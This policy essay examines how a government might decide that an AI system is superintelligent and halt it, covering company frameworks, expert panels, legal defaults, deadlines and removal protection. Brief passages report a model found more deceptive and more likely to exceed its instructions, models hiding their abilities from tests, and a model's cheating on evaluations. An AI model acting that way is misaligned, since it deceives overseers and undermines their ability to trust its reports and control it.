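No public body yet decides whether an AI system is superintelligent. The closest equivalents are the decisions AI companies make about their own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous abilities. A group of company leaders recommends deployment safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

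On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking. The evidence was preliminary, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Many Astra projects had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

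"Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of proof, but it was sensible for measures far less drastic than abandoning the model. The final rating required firmer evidence but did not trigger a halt, because the framework requires only that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, starting during development. A government that copied this arrangement could find a system superintelligent and still let its developer sell it without delay.

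OpenAI is also rewriting the framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There are good reasons to update a document that largely dates from 2023. But Aguilera Briones would have outsiders ask who wrote a threshold, who may revise it, who certifies the result and who profits from the verdict, and in this case the answer to each question is OpenAI.

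Companies sometimes decide against their own interests. thezvi reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The loss was limited, since OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, contains a threshold closer to superintelligence: a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, major advances require approval from senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes.

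Whether METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, meets this threshold depends on the standard of proof. A company that required clear and convincing proof would conclude that it had not crossed the threshold, while one that asked whether it could rule out a crossing would find that it couldn't. The result also depends on whether acceleration from causes other than AI counts. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would account for an acceleration of only about 1.5.

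Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In early November Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. So Anthropic will interpret "sustained" and choose the standard of proof already knowing METR's figure. A public body could avoid the suspicion that it chose its standard to fit the result by publishing its measure, the period covered and the required level of confidence before it asks for the data.

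## Separating the technical finding from the decision to halt

Anthropic measures how much its models speed up its own research and also decides how to respond to the result. A law could split these jobs, so that experts report what a system can do and how sure they are, and an elected or otherwise accountable official decides whether to stop it. Being good at testing models doesn't give experts the right to decide how much risk the public should bear. An official who answers to voters has a better claim to decide that, but usually can't judge the tests.

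The law must also specify how far the finding controls the halt decision. It could treat the finding as advice, which the official may reject for any reason. It could make the finding binding on science only, so that the official must accept what the experts say about the system but may still decline to halt it. Or the finding could trigger the halt automatically. Suppose a panel finds that a model is superintelligent:

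| The official... | Advice | Binding on science only | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees and wants a halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| thinks the panel misread the tests | No halt | Must accept the finding | Halt |
| accepts the finding but fears the cost of a halt | No halt | No halt | Halt |
| does nothing | No halt | No halt | Halt |

The pending American bills all treat outside experts' findings as advice.

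### How the WHO declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used the advisory arrangement for years. Under the International Health Regulations, a committee of outside experts advises its Director-General on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General "makes the final decision", according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020).

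The Director-General also decides when the committee meets, and in 2014 this delayed the declaration of an Ebola emergency. Guinea reported an outbreak in March, and by late June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene the committee until August. On its advice, she declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails later published by the Associated Press showed that senior staff had discussed a declaration in June, and that some feared it would anger the affected countries or hurt their economies. An independent review called the delay unjustifiable. An earlier declaration might not have prevented most of the epidemic's 11,000 deaths, since it would not have supplied doctors or beds. But the committee could not have caused the delay, because it had not been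 convened. An AI panel should therefore be able to convene itself.

When WHO's emergency committee met in January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus, China had 557 confirmed cases. Committee members "expressed divergent views", according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). They advised against declaring an emergency yet and suggested meeting again within days. Tedros Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one, as Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported. He declared a global emergency on 30 January, when China had about 7,700 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many. Part of the increase came from more testing.

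Discretion can also speed up a decision. In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros declared one anyway.

Several members of the 2020 committee disliked having to either declare an emergency or issue no alert, and the committee asked for an intermediate level. The amended regulations, in force since September 2025, instead add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency in which a communicable disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so, and which needs a coordinated response from whole governments. The new level may help to mobilise countries in a severe outbreak, but it would not have helped a committee that was unsure whether to declare an emergency at all. An AI law could include the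 lower level that the committee wanted, and a divided panel might be able to agree on, such as a formal warning that requires more tests while work continues.

The WHO comparison probably understates the difficulty for AI. A WHO declaration leads only to recommendations, which governments may ignore. A halt would bind a company with a lot of money at stake, so the official would face more pressure to wait. Outsiders also cannot observe a model inside its developer's data centre, whereas Médecins Sans Frontières could count patients in Guinea.

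### The dismissal of David Nutt

British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal class, but they may ignore its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in Class C, the least serious class, and the government moved it up to Class B. In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy down from Class A to Class B, and the government refused.

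The council's chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt, had meanwhile published an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. In a lecture published that October, he argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several other council members resigned in protest.

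Ministers were entitled to make the decisions about cannabis and ecstasy, and the public could see that they had rejected the council's advice. But Nutt also accused them of distorting the evidence. An official who may reject advice for any reason can claim that the science is doubtful when his real objection is political. American drug law makes this harder, because the health department's scientific evaluation binds the drug agency. Under a similar AI law, a minister could refuse to halt a system but would have to accept the panel's finding and say publicly what outweighed it.

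Johnson's side had a point too, because a ranking of drugs by harm is not purely a matter of fact. Nutt and his colleagues had published a scale in 2007 that averaged a drug's scores for nine kinds of harm. On a simpler scale with only two kinds, drug A might score 3 for harm to its user and 1 for harm to others, while drug B scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, A averages 2 and B averages 1.5, so A is worse. If harm to others counts three times as much, A averages 1.5 and B averages 1.75, so B is worse. Pharmacologists can supply the scores, but they have no special authority over the weights.

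The same problem arises in deciding whether an AI system exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. If the panel chooses the tasks and how much each one counts, it has already made part of the policy decision.

### A court for scientific facts

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an institution that would rule only on scientific facts. It became known as the science court. He thought that scientists who advised governments on a contested technology often let their politics influence how they described the evidence.

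In 1976, a presidential advisory group worked out a procedure for judging factual claims in a dispute. Each side would appoint a scientist to argue its case and submit a list of factual claims. The other side would accept or challenge each claim, and the two would try to settle their differences. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, would hear evidence and cross-examination on the remaining claims, then publish their conclusions without making recommendations. In an AI case, they might rule on whether a model can carry out a month of research without help, but not on whether anyone should be allowed to train it.

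The government never ran the planned test of the court. Critics doubted that facts and values separate so cleanly. Somebody has to choose the questions, and a court that considers only a power line's effects on health, for instance, leaves out whether anybody needs the line. Some factual questions also can't be answered by any feasible experiment. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the example of a very low dose of radiation that might raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Confirming the effect directly would take about eight billion mice. Experts still answer such questions, and their attitude to risk may take the place of the missing evidence. Whether a superintelligent system would stay under control is a question of this kind, because nobody can run enough trials to measure how often control fails.

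The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general objection in 1953. He argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A panel that announces "this model is superintelligent" has therefore weighed, at least implicitly, the harm of halting a model that isn't superintelligent against the harm of failing to halt one that is.

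Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, gave what is still the best reply, which is that scientists need not accept or reject the hypothesis at all. They can report its probability and let somebody else decide whether it is high enough to act on. Some value judgements remain, because the probability depends on earlier choices about method, such as how METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But a panel can publish the result under each method and explain what the choice between them depends on. Cross-examination would help expose any choices the panel had overlooked. Giving the whole decision to one body would not remove the value judgements either, and would make them harder to see.

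Jeffrey's reply works only if an official receives the probability and decides what to do. An automatic trigger needs a yes or a no, so unless the legislature has set the required probability in advance, the experts will have to choose it.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has adopted a separation for AI much like Kantrowitz's. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with a mandate to assess the science but not prescribe policy, according to CADE, a digital policy project. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Governments discuss what to do in a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

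Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, defended the split when it published its first report on 1 July 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's role and that making them would politicise its work. Another journalist objected that climate scientists had once concentrated on explaining the science, and it had not worked. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the example of the political wrangling over a summary by the UN's climate panel.

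The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) nevertheless warns fairly bluntly that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that existing tests are vulnerable to models that hide their abilities. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late by the time they have it. It also finds that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share.

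Even this panel did not keep entirely to facts. Its report states that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. Both statements are policy advice, even if many people would agree with them. A panel with the power to make legally binding findings would have to be much stricter, because a developer's lawyers would look for such sentences.

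The panel's way of reaching agreement would also need to change. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, described the report as the "floor of our concern", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring consensus is a poor way to report a small chance of disaster, though it is sensible for a report that governments in Washington and Beijing will both read. Suppose 30 of the 40 members put the probability that a system is superintelligent at 5%, and the other ten put it at 40%. A consensus text might call superintelligence unlikely, yet the average estimate is almost 14%, which would justify a halt if the law set the bar at 10%. The official needs to see all 40 estimates and the reasons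 for them.

Some critics complain that the panel neglects AGI. *The UN's New AI Panel*, an opinion article in Fair Observer (April 2026), argued that AGI is a distinct and far greater danger than today's AI and should be the panel's main concern. It preferred the work of a rival expert group, set up by a non-profit council of former General Assembly presidents. That group had recommended a global observatory, international certification, a UN agency for AGI and an emergency session of the General Assembly.

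The panel's first report came out after the article and partly answers it. The report covers loss of control, deception and the use of AI to build better AI, which are the main reasons people fear AGI. But it names AGI and superintelligence only once, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted, and it offers no test for either. The panel could supply evidence for deciding whether a system qualifies, but nobody has asked it to decide. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it would not cover a government's secret military project.

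The panel's pace is another problem. Its 40 members had never worked together and still wrote the report quickly, in about six weeks, but the report's figures stop in May. The next annual report is meant for a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel can issue shorter briefs in between, and a ruling on a particular model would need something more like those briefs.

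### Who would certify a consensus?

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also divides the question between scientists and the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than definitions that require only "most domains" or "a broad range".

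The Statement does not name anyone to certify either condition. This is normal for a public appeal, but a law would have to name someone and define who counts as a scientist and how much agreement counts as broad. On a panel of 40, five dissenters could keep the ban in force if the law required 90% agreement, and 11 could if it required 75%. Whoever appointed the members could change the result by replacing a few of them.

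The UN panel is an obvious candidate to make the technical finding. Whether a particular method would keep a system under control is a factual question, so it might fit the panel's mandate. "Safely" is harder to judge because it depends on how much risk people will accept. Developers would also object that Bengio signed the Statement and would be judging whether the Statement's condition had been met. Excluding everyone who has taken a public position would remove many of the people who know most about the subject.

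Public buy-in is no easier to certify. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, includes polling quoted by the organisers in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Such a poll is reasonable evidence that the public wants a ban, but applying the law would require finding out whether people later wanted to lift it, and the answer might depend on the poll's wording and the country where it was conducted. A vote in the legislature would be a clearer test, although a legislature can approve things that most voters oppose.

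Both of the Statement's conditions apply to lifting a ban, so a deadlocked panel would leave the ban in place. If a panel instead had to find a system superintelligent before anyone could halt it, a deadlock would let the developer continue. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to prefer the Statement's arrangement, though someone would still have to decide that a particular system came within the ban before the ban covered it.

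### Automatic halts and political pressure

An automatic trigger is meant to prevent delays like the one over Ebola. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 comes close to one. Once officials list a species as endangered, federal agencies may not carry out projects that would jeopardise its survival. In 1975 they listed the snail darter, a three-inch fish found near the site of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the dam, although it was almost finished and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. The judges held that the act did not allow the fish's survival to be weighed against the cost.

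Congress ended the halt in 1979 by exempting the dam by statute, after a committee it had created to grant exemptions refused to do so. In 2025 a group of biologists concluded that the snail darter had never been a separate species, though some of the fish's old defenders dispute this. When a classification automatically halts a project, everybody with a stake in the project has a reason to care about the classification. A ruling that a model is superintelligent would attract the same interest, with far more money at stake.

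Officials can also take years to apply an automatic rule. An American law of 1960 forbids colour additives that cause cancer in animals, however small the risk to people. The Food and Drug Administration banned a red dye from cosmetics on this ground in 1990 but did not ban it from food until 2025.

Giving experts' findings legal force gives politicians more reason to replace the experts. In 2025 the American health secretary removed every member of a vaccine panel whose recommendations affect what insurers must cover. A minister who is free to ignore his advisers has less reason to replace them, though Nutt's case shows that he might still do so if they embarrass him.

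Unless the law protects the experts, this pressure could cancel the advantage of an automatic trigger. The real rates are unknown, but suppose a panel that only advises would correctly identify 80% of superintelligent systems, and the official would halt 70% of those. The law would then stop 56% of all superintelligent systems (0.8 × 0.7). An automatic trigger would stop the full 80%, but only if the panel stayed as willing to make the finding. If threats, lobbying or new appointments reduced the panel's detection rate to 50%, the automatic trigger would stop fewer systems than the advisory arrangement.

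An automatic halt would also stop work on harmless systems. In the earlier illustration, a test flagged 95 harmless systems for every 40 superintelligent ones, and an official with discretion could spare some of the 95. These mistaken halts matter less if they are short. A finding could stop the work for some weeks while the official decides whether to extend the halt, and an official who wanted to end it would have to publish reasons without disputing the science. That would limit the harm from a mistaken finding and the official's opportunity to delay.

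The US Constitution complicates this arrangement. Unless the Senate confirms the panel's members, *Arthrex* probably requires that a Senate-confirmed official be able to reverse their findings. Congress could meet that requirement by having the halt take effect unless a confirmed Secretary overturned the finding in writing. The Secretary could leave some findings unreviewed if the panel's members were government officials, as long as he or she had the power to review them all. But if the members were private advisers, a halt that took effect because the Secretary did nothing would be open to legal challenge.

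## Deadlines and what happens when no decision is made

A regulator that fails to decide still affects the outcome, because the activity must be either legal or illegal in the meantime. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split two to two over the results of an electricity auction in New England. Under the Federal Power Act, proposed rates take effect after 60 days unless the commission acts, so the results stood. When opponents sued, a federal appeals court ruled that it had nothing to review, since the commission had issued no order. In 2018 Congress let courts review such deadlocks and required each commissioner to explain their position in writing.

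### Four default outcomes

The default outcome is what happens by law if the deciding body misses its deadline or can't agree. Lawmakers could choose among four default outcomes for a law on superintelligence, and the voting rules of some arms treaties include one.

- **Work may proceed.** The auction results took effect this way, and designation has the same default.
- **Work must stop.** This is the default under licensing.
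- **The question passes to another body.** The committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies sends a case to the president if its members can't agree. In December 2024 it sent him Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the deal within two weeks, and President Trump allowed it on conditions the following June. The second body needs a default too, in case it also fails to decide.
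- **A temporary halt lapses unless somebody renews it.** The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way, as emergency drug orders already do.

The default can matter more than the standard of proof. In the earlier illustration, 50 of 1,000 systems are superintelligent, and a test flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the others. Suppose the body halts every system the test flags but doesn't finish all its reviews on time.

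| Reviews finished on time | Default | Superintelligent systems stopped (of 50) | Other systems stopped (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Proceed | 4 | About 10 |
| 10% | Stop | 49 | About 865 |
| 90% | Proceed | 36 | About 86 |
| 90% | Stop | 41 | About 181 |

If the body finishes only a tenth of its reviews, changing the default from "proceed" to "stop" raises the number of superintelligent systems stopped from 4 to 49, but it also stops many harmless ones. Lowering the standard of proof until the body stopped everything it reviewed would raise the number only from 4 to 5. The default matters much less when the body is quick. The table's figures rest on the assumption that the unfinished reviews are a random sample, but in practice the hard cases take longest, and a superintelligent system would probably be a hard case.

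### The clock in S. 5616

S. 5616, the lapsed Senate bill of 2024, set deadlines without stating a default, so a reader has to work it out from several sections. The text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a copy from an online archive of AI laws, sets out this procedure:

1. The developer runs an evaluation that the government has designed, notifies the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety in writing, and submits the results.
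2. The Under Secretary may open a review, but doesn't have to.
3. The Under Secretary must finish any review within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment after finding that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the weapons and cyber risks that the bill covers, but must notify the developer within five days of completing the review.

Section 8(d), which sets out the developer's duties in the first step, has no waiting period, and Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model only if the Under Secretary has already prohibited it. On a literal reading, work could therefore proceed by default. A developer could release its model on the same day it sent its notice, and could also go ahead if the Under Secretary opened no review or had not finished one.

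Section 8(e) would have let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation. A rule requiring notice 95 days before release would have given the Under Secretary time to finish a review and notify the developer. The Secretary probably could not also have held back a model whose review was still unfinished after those 95 days.

The Under Secretary might have kept the power to ban a model even after missing the 90-day deadline. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court let an agency act after its deadline because Congress had not said that missing it would end the agency's power to act. But the power to ban a model depended on sending notice within five days, so a letter sent on the sixth day would probably have had no effect. Even a valid late ban would have done little about a model whose weights the developer had already published.

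After a ban, the default was reversed. A developer could request another review, which the Under Secretary had to start, prioritize and finish within 90 days. If the Under Secretary missed that deadline, the ban would presumably continue, because no clause in the bill lifted it. The bill also did not limit the number of requests, so a company with a banned model could keep a small office busy while its rivals released new models without review.

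### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act has used both simple defaults. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and took action. Since then, companies have had to wait for an affirmative ruling. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) used EPA data to examine review times after the change.

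Under the old law, EPA made formal determinations on about 20% of submissions. Staff could look at a chemical and see no reason to object, so silence didn't always mean neglect. The new law required a ruling on every submission, but the programme's funding stayed roughly level for six years. Typically, fewer than 10% of the reviews EPA completed from 2017 to 2022 were done within 90 days, and between 53% and 90% took at least 181 days. A tenth of the chemicals submitted in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

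EPA denies that it missed these deadlines. Its regulations let a company "voluntarily" suspend the 90-day period, and EPA obtained suspensions in almost all cases. A company has little reason to refuse, because it can't make the chemical without a ruling. EPA can also formally extend a review by up to 90 days, but it must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. EPA had used that power only once, after a government shutdown.

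EPA mainly blamed the delays on a lack of staff. In June 2022 its new chemicals division had just two human health assessors. Companies caused some of the delay by supplying data late, which forced EPA to redo its risk assessments. Industry representatives told GAO that slow reviews keep older chemicals, which are typically less safe than the new ones, in use. An environmental group answered that the law is meant to ensure thorough reviews, so speed is the wrong measure.

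An agency that is required to rule may still rule carelessly. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that an advocacy group has accused EPA managers of altering risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market. An AI regulator whose delays were costing a developer billions of dollars would probably face much stronger pressure.

EPA was also late with chemicals already on the market. It missed the deadline for nine of its first ten risk evaluations by two to seven months, but companies could keep selling those chemicals in the meantime. The agency was slow under both defaults, and the default determined whether the public or the companies bore the burden of the delay.

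An AI regulator would have far fewer cases than the hundreds the EPA receives each year, but each would be harder. The regulator would also have to compete with AI companies for the people who can test frontier models.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can affect decisions even if missing it triggers no automatic decision. If the FDA is late in reviewing a drug, the drug stays off the market. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees, and in return it has promised to decide most applications on time. By 2008, its target was to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months.

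*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with that of other drugs. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. Daniel Carpenter later examined an FDA for AI with Ezell.

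The original figures were 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction in July 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so moving a few drugs between groups would change the result considerably.

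Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suggest the problems arise because officials cut short the final stage of a review, when they settle the warnings and the plans for managing risks. Officials have an incentive to do this because a missed deadline is obvious at once and can cost the agency money, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

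Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute the safety finding. They say the 2012 study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear data errors, and that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct for both. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in the agency's reputation, but the criticism is plausible. A drug still under review just before the deadline may be a difficult case, and difficult drugs may cause more harm no matter how long the review takes.

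Officials also hurry to meet deadlines that nobody has set for them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8.5% if they had been spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, and drugs approved at those times had more adverse effects, including deaths. This study, too, can't prove that haste caused the harm.

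There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but only suggestive evidence that they make decisions worse. An AI law should still take that possibility into account, because officials who are short of time will be tempted to make whichever decision needs less justification. If the law requires a detailed written finding before halting a system but nothing before releasing it, they will be tempted to release it.

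### Hammer clauses

A hammer clause sets a default so unwelcome that the agency or the industry will press for a timely decision. Congress put several in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. It had good reason to doubt that EPA would meet its deadlines, since the agency had issued its main hazardous-waste rules in May 1980, about two years late. According to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law review article, many of the new provisions took effect without any action by EPA.

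The most important hammer concerned land disposal, including landfills. Congress gave EPA five deadlines for setting treatment standards for successive groups of hazardous waste. If EPA set the standards in time, companies could dispose of waste that met them on land. If EPA missed a deadline, the law would forbid land disposal of that group of waste, although the hammer was softer for some groups.

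EPA issued all five sets of rules on schedule. The first four took effect on 8 November 1986, 8 July 1987, 8 August 1988 and 8 June 1989, the dates Congress had set, according to a table reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides. Two of them appeared in the official register 9 and 15 days late. EPA (1990) announced the last set on 8 May 1990, the final deadline.

EPA did not write standards for every waste in the third and fourth groups. Until May 1990, a milder default let companies put wastes without standards in landfills that met certain technical requirements, if the companies certified that they had no practical alternative. Industry and environmental groups then challenged the last set of rules before the D.C. Circuit in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc., et al., Petitioners*, and the judges set aside parts of those rules.

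A statutory hammer, the rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, can be milder than a ban. Congress told EPA to write rules by 31 March 1986 for businesses that produce small quantities of hazardous waste. If EPA had missed the deadline, those businesses would have had to follow a simpler set of rules in the statute itself, but EPA finished about a week early.

An AI law could forbid training runs above 10²⁶ operations after a certain date unless the regulator had published its tests for superintelligence. Developers would then want the regulator to finish on time, much as the waste industry wanted EPA to. But they would also have a reason to press for weak tests, and campaigners who wanted a ban would gain from delay. An automatic ban of this kind is therefore better suited to making a regulator write general rules than to making it decide about a particular system. EPA also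 had from two to five and a half years to meet its deadlines, far longer than anyone proposes for reviewing an AI model.

### Ninety days of AI progress

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months. If ability doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a review of d days.

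| Length of procedure | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act) | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 days (a review under S. 5616) | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 181 days (exceeded by most new-chemical reviews) | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 17 months (MetLife's designation) | 19 times | 56 times |

The longer projections are rough, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The projections also describe the best available models rather than the model under review.

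If work may continue until the regulator decides, a slow regulator may end up ruling on a model that its developer has already used to build the next one. If work must stop until then, a delay of a few months may use up much of the model's commercial life, so the developer will fight hard for an exemption. A shorter review would help with both problems, but some tests can't go much faster. When a task takes a model several days, each test run takes that long, and testers need to repeat it.

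The regulator could instead begin earlier. If developers had to register large training runs in advance, the regulator could choose its tests, examine the training records and test intermediate versions during the run. It would then need the 90 days only for work on the finished model.

### Gaming the clock

When work may proceed by default, a developer gains by using up the regulator's time. It can file an incomplete notice, answer questions slowly, or deliver more logs in the last week than the regulator can review. S. 5616 gave some protection by starting the 90 days only when the Under Secretary accepted the notice. But a developer could release its model before acceptance, although it risked a fine of up to $1 million a day if the filing broke the rules. The Under Secretary could also demand more material, but the 90 days would keep running while the developer collected it.

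A regulator facing a deadline may rush to deny an application. In December 2011 Congress gave President Obama 60 days to decide on a permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline. If he did nothing, the permit would take effect automatically. He refused it in January, saying that the deadline had prevented a full review. The deadline produced an early decision but did not settle the question, since the company applied again a few months later.

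When work must stop by default, the regulator has less reason to hurry. It can keep asking for data, or ask for a suspension that the developer is afraid to refuse. A rival company can also prolong the case by submitting objections that the regulator has to answer.

### Repairing the clock

Under American law, companies planning a large merger must normally wait 30 days before completing it. If regulators ask for more documents in that time, the companies must wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, so a company that answers slowly delays its own merger. An AI law could copy this, but only if it also forbade release while the regulator waited for documents. The law should also list the required documents in advance and limit the number of requests, or the regulator could delay a case indefinitely.

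An interim halt would bar the developer from releasing a model or training it further during the review. Congress could impose this halt by statute on every system above a compute threshold. That would avoid the constitutional objection to letting private advisers stop a company when an official does nothing, because the statute would impose the halt.

The regulator could also close the record well before the deadline, for example on day 60 of 90, and use the remaining time to deliberate. If the developer produced important evidence after that, the deadline would move. For drugs, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or placing some approvals from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before they become final. An AI regulator could likewise have a second team check any clearance it issued in the last few days before a deadline.

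The law doesn't need the same default for every case. It could make the result depend on what the regulator already knows when time runs out:

| Situation when time runs out | Possible default |
|---|---|
| The developer's filing is still incomplete | The model waits, because the clock has not started |
| The review is unfinished, with no warning signs | Work proceeds after one short extension |
| The review is unfinished, but tests or incidents suggest superintelligence | The halt continues, and the case passes to a named official with a new deadline |
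| The regulator has found the system superintelligent and has not answered a request to lift the halt | The halt continues |

The last rule would be harsh on a developer whose system had been wrongly classified. The law should specify what new evidence justifies a request to lift the halt, how often a developer may ask, and how soon the agency must reply. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. The judge normally can't tell the agency what to decide, so the developer would get an answer, but the halt wouldn't end just because the agency was late.

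## Protecting the deciding body from political removal

A deciding body can lose its independence if a politician can replace its members before they rule. A body that could stop the most valuable projects in the economy would face pressure from a government that wanted them to continue. It might also face pressure to stop a company the president disliked, which would help that company's rivals. The traditional American defence against both is removal protection, a rule that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that most bodies that could order a halt cannot have this protection.

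### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

In 1933 President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Roosevelt gave no cause, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the commissioners mainly helped Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the president's executive power, so Congress could protect them from being fired without cause. Congress later created many more independent commissions.

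The Court began to limit that ruling long before overturning it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal at will. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it applied the same rule to the single director of the agency that supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and added that the breadth of an agency's powers made no difference.

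*Collins* also held that decisions an unlawfully protected official has already made are not automatically void. Whoever challenges one must show that the protection caused harm, for example because the president wanted to dismiss the official and could not. A developer could therefore not overturn a halt merely because the commissioners had unlawful protection. But the developer would have a good case if the president had publicly said he would fire them for ordering the halt, which is the situation Congress wrote the protection for.

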